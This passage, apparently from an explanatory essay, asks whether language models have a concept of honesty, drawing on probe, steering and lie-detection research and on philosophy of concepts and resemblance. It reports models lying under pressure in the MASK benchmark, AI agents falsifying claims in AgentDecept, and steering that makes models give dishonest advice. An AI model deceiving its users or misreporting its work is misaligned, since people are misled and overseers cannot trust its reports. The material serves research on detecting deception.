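# Do AI models have the concept of honesty, or only something that resembles it?

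## What does it mean to ask whether a model has the concept of honesty?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on them. Researchers have found patterns of numbers inside trained models that correlate with whether a statement is true or false, and others that correlate with whether an answer is honest or deceptive. They use these patterns to guess when a model is lying, and sometimes to change what it says. A model with such patterns could be described as having the concept of honesty. A sceptic would say it only has something that resembles the concept or occurs in the same situations. Whether these two views conflict depends on what each means by "concept" and "honesty", which are both less clear than they seem.

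### From a prompt to a probe

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set. When the system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message) described the model as a helpful assistant, the model answered that the landing was real. When the system prompt described it as a staunch conspiracy theorist, it answered that the government had filmed the landing on a secret Hollywood set.

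To produce either answer, a model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates each list, partly with information from earlier tokens. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give the example of "bank", which starts out ambiguous and comes to mean a riverbank after the layers add information from "mud" and "fish". After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

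An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. In Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta that much of this research uses, an activation has 8,192 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space. Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation, and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The activation (2, 1) lies 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 along the line, and the activation (−1, 1) lies −1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.2 along it. If activations from honest answers tend to lie further along the line than those from dishonest ones, the direction carries information about honesty.

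A probe is a simple classifier that learns such a direction from labelled examples. The usual kind computes

p(honest) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

where x is the activation, w the direction and b a constant that shifts the cut-off. With the toy direction and b = −1, the first activation gets a probability of 0.73 and the second 0.31. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) the researchers trained one such probe at every layer, on the activation of the last token of each answer. There are other ways to compute a direction, and there may be more than one direction to find. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, repeatedly removed the direction they had found and looked for another in what remained. They counted 20 directions that encode deception in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones, so "the honesty pattern" is often shorthand for a crowd.

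Steering uses a direction to change the output. Adding twice the toy direction to (−1, 1) gives (0.2, 2.6), which raises the component along that direction from 0.2 to 2.2. The later layers then work from the altered numbers. In the best-known case, which Beckmann and Queloz retell, researchers used a pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

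Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random honest answer above a random dishonest one. Suppose a probe gives two honest answers scores of 2.0 and 0.9, and two dishonest ones 1.1 and 0.2. The honest answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and anything below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score dishonest answers higher. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports values above 0.95 for probes tested on the same kind of material they were trained on. Probes trained on other material scored about 0.55 on lies that a model tells to agree with its user.

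A probe with a high AUROC can still work poorly as an alarm. The best probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) for detecting falsified claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsified claims when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

### Truth, truthfulness and honesty

A probe learns from labels, so someone has to decide which answers to label "honest". The conspiracy theorist's answer about the Moon is false, but it is less obviously dishonest.

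A speaker is truthful if its statements are true, and honest if it says what it believes and does not try to mislead. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards for AI speech, states the main difference formally. A truthful system states S only if S is true, while an honest one states S only if it believes S. An "undeluded" system believes S only if S is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with bad information may not be. The formal definition of honesty does not rule out trying to mislead, which a speaker can do with statements it believes.

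The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives cases that distinguish these notions. George mistakenly believes that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and tells Hillary so. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with Valentino the night before. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. In the last case, an actor declares on stage that he is dying.

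| Case | Is the statement true? | Does the speaker believe it? | Does the speaker mean to mislead? | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George's mistake | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mary's answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though hardly honest |
| Ibbieta's answer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The actor's line | No | No | No | No |

The last column follows the traditional definition, in which lying is telling another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it is true. By this definition, Ibbieta lies although his statement is true. Philosophers dispute parts of the definition. Some hold, for example, that a frightened witness who gives false testimony lies even if he doesn't mean anyone to believe it. But most rival definitions keep a condition on what the speaker believes, and few make lying depend on whether the statement is actually false.

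Defining lying by what the speaker believes is awkward for language models, because nobody has settled whether they have beliefs. *Truthful AI* avoids this problem by defining a machine's lie as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no regard for truth. Applied to people, this definition would also mean that Ibbieta did not lie, because what he said was true.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) retains the idea of belief and defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. The researchers then put the model under pressure, for instance by asking for a press statement in which a falsehood would help, and counted a lie whenever the statement contradicted the belief. Among the early 2025 models they list, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7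 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Those models are long out of date. A more lasting result is that, across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). A test of truthfulness would have missed the fall in honesty. Ren and colleagues wrote the intent to mislead into their scenarios and did not check for it in the model, so they measured contradiction under pressure, which is somewhat less than lying in the traditional sense.

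Role-play raises the actor's case again, and it is unclear whose belief should count. Von Klinski and colleagues use the default assistant's belief, so they count the conspiracy theorist's answer as a lie. They chose this for safety, since a user reads the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. On the traditional definition, the answer looks more like a line in a play. The comparison is imperfect because a user who hasn't seen the system prompt may not know, as a theatre audience does, that a role is being played.

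Some evidence suggests that a model, like an actor, can play a character without internally treating the character's false beliefs as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, and the model took on the identity in 98.4% of tests. They then used a truth probe to score falsehoods that the character would have believed, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The training raised the scores of those falsehoods by only 0.05. The persona did have some effect, since falsehoods that the character would have rejected scored even lower. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand and allow that the probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

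### The word, the property, the concept and the representation

The English word "honesty", the property of honesty and the concept of honesty are three different things. The property is a way a speaker can be, even without knowing the word. The concept is what a thinker uses to think about the property. A con artist has an excellent concept of honesty, which he uses to pick his victims, but he lacks the property. A small child who blurts out whatever she thinks may have the property without having the concept.

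A representation of honesty is a state inside a thinker or a machine that stands for the property of honesty. The physical or computational state itself, such as 8,192 numbers or some firing neurons, is called the vehicle, and what the state is about is called its content. Philosophers disagree about what gives a vehicle its content and, separately, about what it is for a thing to have a property.

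Researchers who study the insides of models use "concept" in a weaker sense than this. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) defines a concept as a description, in terms a person can understand, of a pattern that a model has learned to represent. Its examples range from words that begin with "anti-" to legal terminology. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a hidden variable behind a text, such as its tense or sentiment, that takes one of a fixed set of values. Under these definitions, a model that reliably separates honest from dishonest text more or less has the concept of honesty.

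Some researchers set a stricter standard for having a concept. According to *From Found to Designed* (2026), human concepts are structured and combine freely into new ones, and the features that researchers recover from models "fall far short" of that. Part of the evidence is that only a fraction of the features found by a popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, reappear when the tool is retrained, though this may be a flaw in the tool rather than the model.

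### Three views of what a concept is

Philosophers have three main answers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out with the arguments on each side.

On the first view, a concept is a mental representation. Thinking is the processing of inner symbols, and concepts are the symbols a thinker builds beliefs from. This is the default view in cognitive science. Its supporters argue that it explains how people can have an unlimited number of new thoughts, and how a physical process in a brain can also be a piece of reasoning. It relies on the distinction between types and tokens. The word "chair" printed twice is one type with two tokens. Similarly, a person who thinks about birds on Monday and again on Thursday produces two tokens of one concept.

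If this is right, a pattern of activation could be a token of the concept of honesty in the full sense, since the view does not require neurons. But the pattern would have to function as a concept, which includes combining with other concepts. The same representation should appear in the thought that the witness was honest and in the thought that honest witnesses can be mistaken. A probe that only classifies answers as honest or dishonest does not test for this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also raised an objection to the view that applies directly to machines. A chess computer may play as if it thought it should get its queen out early, although its program contains no representation with that content. Similarly, a model might handle honesty well in practice even if researchers found no honesty pattern in its activations.

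The second view holds that a concept is an ability. Having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw suitable inferences about them. Michael Dummett, who defended this view, argued that inner symbols explain nothing, because the meaning of an image or word in the mind also needs explaining. The same objection applies to directions in a model, whose meanings need explaining too. Critics answer that an ability also needs explaining, and that the best explanation probably involves inner representations.

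On the ability view, no single pattern could be the concept of honesty, in a model or in a person, though a pattern might help produce the ability. The evidence for the concept would be performance over many cases, like George's and Mary's. With people, a few questions are enough, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Somebody who can define a haiku, for example, has probably understood what one is. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this inference depends on facts about human error. A model could pass the same few questions and still misunderstand the concept in ways no human would.

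On the third view, concepts are abstract objects, usually what Gottlob Frege called senses. A sense is a way of presenting a thing. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man but present him differently, which is why it can be informative to learn that Orwell is Blair. Similarly, "saying what one believes" and "saying what the trainers reward" might pick out exactly the same answers in a training set, but they would still be different concepts of honesty, because it would be informative to learn that they picked out the same answers.

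If concepts are senses, which are abstract objects with no location, then no pattern of activation could be the concept of honesty. A model could at most grasp the concept or express it. A human brain would not contain the concept either. Christopher Peacocke, who takes concepts to be senses, allows that one concept may have different mental representations in different individuals, so a representation made of 8,192 numbers could be one of them. The weakness of this view is that "grasp" is a metaphor for a relation between minds and abstract objects that nobody has explained to general satisfaction, so it is hard to say what a model would have to do to grasp a concept.

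The camps disagree about what explains thought, not just about how to use the word "concept". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers giving each camp its own numbered version of the word, but objects that this would make almost any real dispute look verbal. Separate words are still useful for models, because a model might have a representation of honesty but only a patchy ability to apply it.

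### Three readings of the question

Someone who asks whether a model has the concept of honesty may want to know whether a certain pattern of activation is an instance of that concept. They may want to know whether the pattern is about honesty or about something that often accompanies it, such as following instructions. Or they may want to know whether the model is honest.

Anything in a model that is a token of the concept of honesty must be about honesty. But something can be about honesty without being a token of the concept, as the written word "honesty" is. On the ability view and the abstract view, nothing in a model is a token of the concept, though something in it could still be about honesty.

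The third question is nearly independent of the other two, as the probe in *AgentDecept* shows. The probe classified the behaviour of agents running on Google's Gemini, but it used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed records of what the agents did. A pattern in GLM's activations was therefore correlated with falsification by Gemini. That pattern may be about dishonesty, and on the first view of concepts it might be a token of the concept. But it isn't evidence either way about whether GLM is honest, because Gemini produced the falsehoods.

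A model can also have much of the concept of honesty without behaving honestly. Ren and colleagues found that models which had lied under pressure would often report afterwards that they had lied. Such a model can apply the concept to its own conduct, which on the ability view is a good part of having it. Conversely, a stock-control program that prints only what its database holds never contradicts its own records, though nothing in it represents honesty.

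## How do researchers find a representation of honesty inside a model?

Researchers usually start with two sets of texts that differ in honesty and in as little else as possible. They run the model on each text and record an activation, often from the last token at one of the middle layers. They compute a direction from the two sets of activations and check that it also separates honest from dishonest texts that they held back. Then they steer the model with the direction to see whether its answers become more honest.

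### Computing the direction

The simplest way to get a direction is to average the activations in each set and subtract one average from the other. Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation, where the first encodes how honest an answer is and the second how formal. Without knowing this, researchers record (2, 0) and (2, 2) from two honest answers, and (0, 0) and (0, 2) from two dishonest ones. The averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1), so the difference is (2, 0). This direction tracks only honesty, because each set contains one casual and one formal answer, so formality cancels out.

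Now suppose the honest answers are also more formal and sit at (2, 2) and (2, 4). Their average is (2, 3), and the difference becomes (2, 2), which points halfway between honesty and formality. The midpoint of the two averages, (1, 2), scores 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 6 along this direction, so the researchers might count anything above 6 as honest. Held-out answers of the same kind won't reveal the problem, because an honest formal answer at (2, 3) scores 10 and a dishonest casual one at (0, 1) scores 2. But a formal lie at (0, 4) scores 8 and is counted as honest, while a casual honest answer at (2, 0) scores 4 and is counted as dishonest. Steering with (2, 2) would make answers more formal as well as more honest. A feature that varies with the target in the training data, as formality does here, is called a confounder.

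The other common method is logistic regression, which fits a probe's direction to the labels. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) points out that this direction can differ from the one in which truth shifts activations, even without a confounder. Suppose truth shifts an activation by (2, 0), and an unrelated feature shifts it by (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often in true and false statements. Two true statements might then sit at (1, −1) and (3, 1), and two false ones at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The difference of averages is (2, 0), which matches the effect of truth but classifies badly, because the true statement at (1, −1) and the false one at (1, 1) get the same score. Logistic regression finds a direction like (1, −1), which separates the statements perfectly, scoring both true ones 2 and both false ones 0. But adding (1, −1) to an activation is the same as adding the truth shift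 (2, 0) and subtracting (1, 1), which also changes the unrelated feature, so the best direction for detecting truth may not be the best one for changing it.

### Instructions to be honest or dishonest

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied a version of the recipe to honesty. They put each of a set of true statements after an instruction to be honest, then put the same statement after an instruction to be dishonest. At every token, they recorded the activation under both instructions and took the difference. They flipped the sign of every second difference, then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the resulting set varied most. They flipped the signs because this analysis begins by subtracting the average, which would otherwise remove whatever all the differences share. Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough.

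The resulting direction distinguished the two instructions on held-out examples with over 90% accuracy. Zou and colleagues also tested it in situations that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to. In one scenario, a student with a D− has thrown out the teacher's gradebook and must report the grade on the honour system. The model first answered that it would admit to the D−. When the prompt added that it needed to avoid a bad grade, it claimed a B+, and a lie detector built from the direction responded more strongly. The detector also responded when the model was only considering the lie, for example when it remarked on which grade would raise suspicion. These are single demonstrations, and Zou and colleagues left a systematic test of the detector to later work.

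Steering worked both ways. Subtracting the direction made a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain place the highest mountain in the United States instead. Adding it made a model prompted to lie give the right answer. Golechha and Dao (2024), in *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations*, repeated the procedure on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Adding the dishonesty direction at one of its 32 layers made its advice dishonest on all 20 test questions. For instance, the model switched from yes to no when asked whether to confess to taking credit for a colleague's work. The direction didn't seem to work just by making words related to deception more likely. When they converted it directly into probabilities for the next token, "fake" and "secret" came first, but with less than 1% each, and the rest of the top ten included "rub" and "Fine".

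Zou and colleagues extracted a separate direction for truthfulness, using question-and-answer pairs and a prompt about how truthful each answer was. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. When they scored three Llama 2 chat models by the answer each gave the highest probability, average accuracy was 32.3%. When they scored the same models by the truthfulness direction, it was between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on which of three small sets of examples they had used to extract the direction. They concluded that the models have "a consistent internal concept of truthfulness" and often give answers that depart from it. The claim about the models' answers is less secure, because a model may give a misconception a high probability simply because people often write it.

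They also steered the models on this benchmark. A fixed honesty direction raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 35.9% to 42.4%. A direction computed separately for each question, from the difference between asking for a truthful answer and asking for an untruthful one, raised the score to 54.0% but took more than three times as much computation.

### True and false sentences

Marks and Tegmark looked for a representation of truth rather than honesty. They used simple sentences about which city is in which country, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger, along with negated versions of some of them. To find where in the model to look, they asked Llama 2 whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, then replaced single activations with ones recorded when the sentence said "Toronto". The replacements that moved the answer towards "true" included those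 at the sentence's last word and full stop, which suggested that the model stores a summary of the whole sentence there.

In the two larger models studied, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. It is hard to think of a superficial feature that the two kinds of sentence share, but one candidate is how likely the text is, because true sentences are often more likely than false ones. Negation reverses this, since the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". For the negated Spanish sentences, truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.89. Probes trained to detect likely text did worse than chance when truth and likelihood were negatively correlated in this way, so the models must encode something about truth beyond likelihood.

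The choice of method mattered most for steering. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations on false translations and measured how far the model came to treat them as true, where 0 is no effect and 1 is the model's confidence in true sentences. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference of averages taken from the city sentences and their negations scored 0.85. Logistic regression on the same sentences scored only 0.33, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. The direction for likely text scored 0.70 despite being a poor classifier of truth, and this result remained unexplained. Marks and Tegmark also note that their sentences were all uncontroversial, so they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

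The two 2023 studies label different things. In Zou and colleagues' honesty experiment, both sets contain the same true sentences, and the label records the instruction. *The Geometry of Truth* uses no instruction and labels each sentence as true or false. Marks and Tegmark's definition of truth explicitly excludes deception and false answers that a user has asked for. George's sincere mistake about weapons of mass destruction should therefore score low on a truth probe and high on an honesty probe, so a single direction used for both would give the wrong score for at least one.

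### A thousand concepts from stories

The recipe needs matched examples for every concept, and for years people had to collect these by hand. In October 2026, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues had two language models write them instead (*From Stories to Features*). For each of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as truthfulness and lying, people supplied only a short description of the contrast. The writing model invented a situation and told one story for each side, with the same characters and events. The stories cover five languages and ten genres, from diaries to news reports. Producing 1,000 stories per side cost about $500 in total. A second model then read the stories, and the researchers averaged its activations over each story, leaving out the first 50 tokens, and took the difference between the two sides.

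The researchers insisted on pairs of contrasting concepts because a single word doesn't determine a direction. For example, a vector for "calm" computed against the average of many other emotions mostly measures whether an emotion is pleasant, while one computed against "anxious" measures something closer to calm.

Eight stories per side were enough to classify held-out stories fairly well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93 for three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. But two vectors built from different sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. With 500 stories per side, the similarity was above 0.99. A probe can evidently classify well long before its direction has settled, so a high AUROC from a small set of examples is weak evidence that anyone has found *the* direction for a concept.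 Truthfulness against lying was among the slowest 5% of pairs to settle in every model. Pairs settle more slowly when their two sides use similar words, and liars may use much the same words as honest people.

The vectors also worked on groups of stories that weren't used to make them. The median AUROC was at least 0.997 for a language left out of the training stories and at least 0.993 for stories by the other writing model. To test the vectors on real text, Scherbakov and colleagues searched 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages for the strongest matches to each side of each pair, then asked another language model whether the marked words expressed the concept. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in each model studied, but it confirmed only about half of the top-ranked texts overall. The vectors are good enough for finding examples of a concept, but false alarms are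 probably much more common in ordinary text than in the stories.

To measure how well steering worked, they had the same judge rate each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, stayed on topic and read fluently, and took the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2, and at the best settings the three models averaged 1.18, 1.24 and 1.27. Unsteered answers can also score above zero, so steering doesn't account for the whole score. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to argue that it was better than rival systems. Steering towards honesty about its limits made it offer to discuss its capabilities and limitations, while steering towards overclaiming made it call itself "the ultimate genius". Strong steering can also degrade the writing, and at the highest strength 47% of Qwen's answers steered towards the second side of a pair became heavily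 repetitive.

Here the labels record how a character in a story behaves. The model reading the story isn't being honest or dishonest itself. Scherbakov and colleagues treat a high score only as evidence for a concept, since a related direction could also produce it.

### Why would training on text produce a truth direction?

The sentences in a language model's training data aren't labeled true or false, and the model has to predict both kinds. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that distinguishing true statements from false ones helps with prediction because statements of the same kind tend to occur near each other. For example, someone who has just called the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most people to then say that the Earth is flat.

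Researchers tested the idea in a toy world where every text makes two claims, each pairing a subject with an attribute, such as "the capital of France" and "Paris". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are picked at random from a list of A possible attributes. A hidden bit, true or false, therefore determines how both attributes are chosen. A model that has memorised the facts can work out the bit from the first claim, because a random attribute is almost never correct.

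The benefit shows up when the model predicts the second attribute. The training loss for a token is −log of the probability that the model gave it, so less surprise means a lower loss. A model that ignores the bit should give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and each wrong one (1 − ρ)/A. When A is large, its average loss is

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/A).

A model that knows the bit has no loss on true texts, where it is certain of the answer, and a loss of log A on false ones, where it can only guess. Its average loss is (1 − ρ) log A. Subtracting this from the first expression leaves

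−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

which is the entropy of the hidden bit. With logarithms to base 2, the saving is a full bit per text if half the texts are true, and still about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Training therefore rewards a model for tracking truth, even though no one has labelled anything as true.

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on texts of which 99% were true, it memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of data. It abruptly began to encode true and false along a direction only after about 7,500 batches. In a simplified version, they found that the model retrieves the attribute it predicts and subtracts the one in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel, and the resulting vector is short. The model then rescales every vector to a standard length, as language models routinely do. This turns the difference in length into a difference in direction, and makes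 the next prediction more confident after a true claim than after a false one.

The evidence from realistic text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, pairs of events labelled "certainly false" occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But such a label usually means that the article presents the event as not having happened, so an accurate report that a plane didn't crash would count. In the language model Llama 3 8B, the probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times as high after two true sentences as after two false ones. A probe separated true from false sentences in that model with over 95% accuracy. Adding the difference of averages tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. These results fit the theory, but Ravfogel and colleagues say their mechanism is probably not the only one that can produce a truth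 direction.

In the toy world, a "true" statement is one that agrees with most of the training data on its subject, and a liar looks the same as someone who is badly informed. The theory explains a direction for truth, or perhaps for the reliability of a source, but not yet one for honesty. A similar explanation might work for honesty, since stories about liars continue differently from those about honest mistakes. A liar tries to hide the lie, for example, while a mistaken person may thank you for the correction. A model would predict both kinds of story better if it tracked what a speaker believes as well as what she says.

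### The case that the direction is the concept

If concepts are mental representations, these results make the honesty direction a serious candidate for the model's concept of honesty. A concept should apply to cases very different from those it was learned from, and the direction that Zou and colleagues found with instructions and plain facts also responded to a student's lie about a grade. People use the concept of lying when they plan or suspect a lie as well as when they tell one, and the direction also responded to planning a lie. A concept should affect what a thinker says, and changing the direction made models lie or stop lying. A concept also should not be tied to one language, and the story vectors worked in languages that weren't used to make them.

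Concepts should also combine, and there is some evidence of this for directions other than honesty. Risk, for example, depends on how likely the possible outcomes are and how bad they would be. Zou and colleagues extracted separate directions for probability, utility (how good an outcome is) and risk. They calculated the risk of various scenarios from the first two, and the results were clearly correlated with the values from the risk direction. The directions therefore seem to be related roughly as the concepts are.

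A defender can add that training favors such representations, so we need not treat them as an accident of the probe. She can also compare the evidence with what we would accept for a human brain. Suppose a neuroscientist found a pattern of brain activity that appeared when a woman lied, considered lying or read about a liar in any of her languages, and that strengthening or weakening the pattern made her deceitful or candid. We would naturally say that the neuroscientist had found her concept of honesty, or at least the part of her brain activity that carries it. If the evidence for a language model is of the same kind, the defender argues, we should draw the same conclusion.

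## Is resemblance enough for a representation to be of honesty?

The honesty direction resembles honesty at least loosely, since honest answers tend to fall towards one end of it and dishonest answers towards the other. A sceptic who thinks a model only has something that resembles the concept can accept this. A defender might reply that resemblance is enough for representation, though few philosophers accept this, even for portraits. On this view, a portrait is of a certain person because it looks like that person, so a pattern that is enough like honesty would represent honesty.

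### Portraits, castles and ants

In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that resemblance and representation are different kinds of relation. An object always resembles itself but rarely represents itself. Resemblance also runs both ways, while representation usually doesn't. The Duke of Wellington resembles his portrait as much as it resembles him, but he doesn't represent it. Even close resemblance isn't enough for representation. Two cars from the same assembly line are almost exactly alike, but neither is a picture of the other. A painting of a castle represents the castle, even though it is more like any other painting than it is like a castle.

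Goodman later added that any two things resemble each other in some respect. A lie and a grand piano, for example, both came into existence after the dinosaurs died out. Saying that a pattern resembles honesty therefore means little until someone specifies in what respect, and choosing that respect is most of the task of explaining how the pattern could represent honesty. Physically, a list of 8,192 numbers resembles every other such list far more than it resembles an honest witness.

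In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagines an ant crawling across sand. By chance, the line it leaves looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam thinks the ant hasn't drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him or a picture of him and didn't intend to depict anyone. He thinks the same would be true if the line had happened to spell out Churchill's name. But the name printed in a history book does refer to Churchill, although it looks nothing like him. So resemblance is neither enough for representation nor necessary for it.

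Training is less accidental than the ant's walk. If Ravfogel and colleagues are right, for instance, truth directions develop because they help a model predict text. But a defender of the resemblance view who makes this point is relying partly on how the pattern arose, not on resemblance alone.

### Shared structure

A better version of the proposal is that a representation shares the structure of what it represents. A street map doesn't look much like a city, but its marks are arranged like the places they stand for. If the station is twice as far from the castle as from the river, its mark is twice as far from the castle's mark as from the river's. Two sets have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if we can pair their members so that a relation holds between members of one set exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other. On this proposal, a model's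 activations represent honest and dishonest cases by standing in relations that correspond to the relations between the cases.

The proposal suits neural networks because we can learn little from a single activation by itself. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) describe training word vectors twice on the same data with the same algorithm. The vector for "cat" points in a different direction each time, because training starts from random numbers. But both times it is close to "kitten" and far from "truck", and a simple transformation turns one set of vectors into the other.

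In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman identified a serious problem with bare structure. Bertrand Russell had argued that physics tells us only the structure of the world, meaning how its parts are related but not what the parts or the relations are. Newman replied, and Russell conceded, that this would tell us almost nothing except how many parts there are. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee finish a race in that order. We can give a coin, a key, a stamp and a button the same structure by defining a relation that holds between the coin and each of the other three, between the key and each of the last two, and between the stamp and the button. A suitable relation always exists because, for a mathematician, a relation is just a set of pairs.

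Any four activations would likewise have the same structure as any four cases of honesty under some relation. A structuralist must therefore say which relations count. Distance between activations is a sensible choice, because nobody can redefine it to get a match, and a random set of activations is very unlikely to have the right distances. But the distances can still match in more than one way.

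### Four cases on a square

A toy model might place four statements at the corners of a square, one for each combination of honest or dishonest and true or false. The horizontal position is 1 for honest and 0 for dishonest, and the vertical position is 1 for true and 0 for false. The last column of the table gives each position after swapping the axes.

| Case | Honest? | True? | Position | After the swap |
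|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest, true report | Yes | Yes | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| George's mistake | Yes | No | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Ibbieta's answer | No | Yes | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| An ordinary lie | No | No | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

George's mistake and Ibbieta's answer have changed places, but every distance is the same as before. George's mistake is still 1 from the true report, 1 from the ordinary lie, and √2 (about 1.41) from Ibbieta's answer. The horizontal axis now separates true statements from false ones, so someone who knew only the distances couldn't tell which axis was honesty.

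There are 24 ways to put four cases at four corners. The distances rule out the 16 that put the true report next to the ordinary lie instead of opposite it. Of the 8 that remain, 4 put honesty on the horizontal axis and 4 put it on the vertical one.

Labels would break the tie, because somebody who knows which activation came from George's mistake and which from the ordinary lie can work out the other two corners from the distances. Researchers who train a probe supply this kind of information, since they know which text produced each activation. But then what the axis stands for depends partly on the link between texts and activations, and not only on the geometry.

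Structuralists can reply that a square is unusually symmetrical, and that in richer structures the distances determine the right arrangement without labels. Suppose Mary's answer about Valentino, which was true but hardly honest, is added at (0.3, 1). It is 0.3 from Ibbieta's answer, 0.7 from the true report, about 1.04 from the ordinary lie and about 1.22 from George's mistake. Swapping the axes would move it to (1, 0.3), where the model has nothing. Only one of the 8 arrangements now gives the right distances. With hundreds of cases, a second match would usually be a remarkable coincidence.

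There is some evidence that this works for ordinary objects. Ramidi and Scharp report an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues tried to match images to words without any paired examples, using only the distances between representations within a vision model and within a language model. With ten classes there are 3,628,800 possible matchings, and the best fit was up to 100% correct. A more scalable version of the method correctly classified 51.1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, where guessing would get 10%. A few labels can also help a lot. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation of how children learn words, in which a program had to match two new words to two new images. It was right about 80% of the time when it already knew 21 concepts, and about 90% when it knew 83.

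Honesty is probably harder to pick out than cats and trucks. Most honest statements are also true, so cases like George's and Ibbieta's, which distinguish honesty from truth, are relatively rare. If two properties always occur together in a collection, as honesty and saying what the trainers reward might, no amount of structure helps to distinguish them.

Structuralists can also reply that structure counts toward what a system represents only if the system uses it. A tourist who measures distances on a map of Lyon to choose the shorter walk is using it as a map of Lyon, even if it also fits a town in Canada. In the square, suppose the model uses the horizontal axis to predict whether a speaker will go on hiding something, and the vertical axis to predict whether what she says matches an encyclopedia. The horizontal axis is then the better candidate for representing honesty, although the distances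 haven't changed. This reply also deals with Newman's coin and key, because nobody uses the relation between them, and with Goodman's point about symmetry, because people don't walk around Lyon to find their way on the map. But it makes representation depend on use as well as resemblance.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If separately trained models kept arriving at the same structure, it would be natural to think they had got it from the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They see images and texts as projections of one underlying world, like the shadows in Plato's cave. They expect convergence because a model that has to do more tasks has fewer representations to choose from, and a larger model is more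 likely to find the best one.

To test this, they had to compare models whose activations may have different numbers of dimensions. They did so by comparing distances, in roughly the following steps.

1. Take a set of pictures with captions, in this case from Wikipedia. Run the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and record an activation for each.
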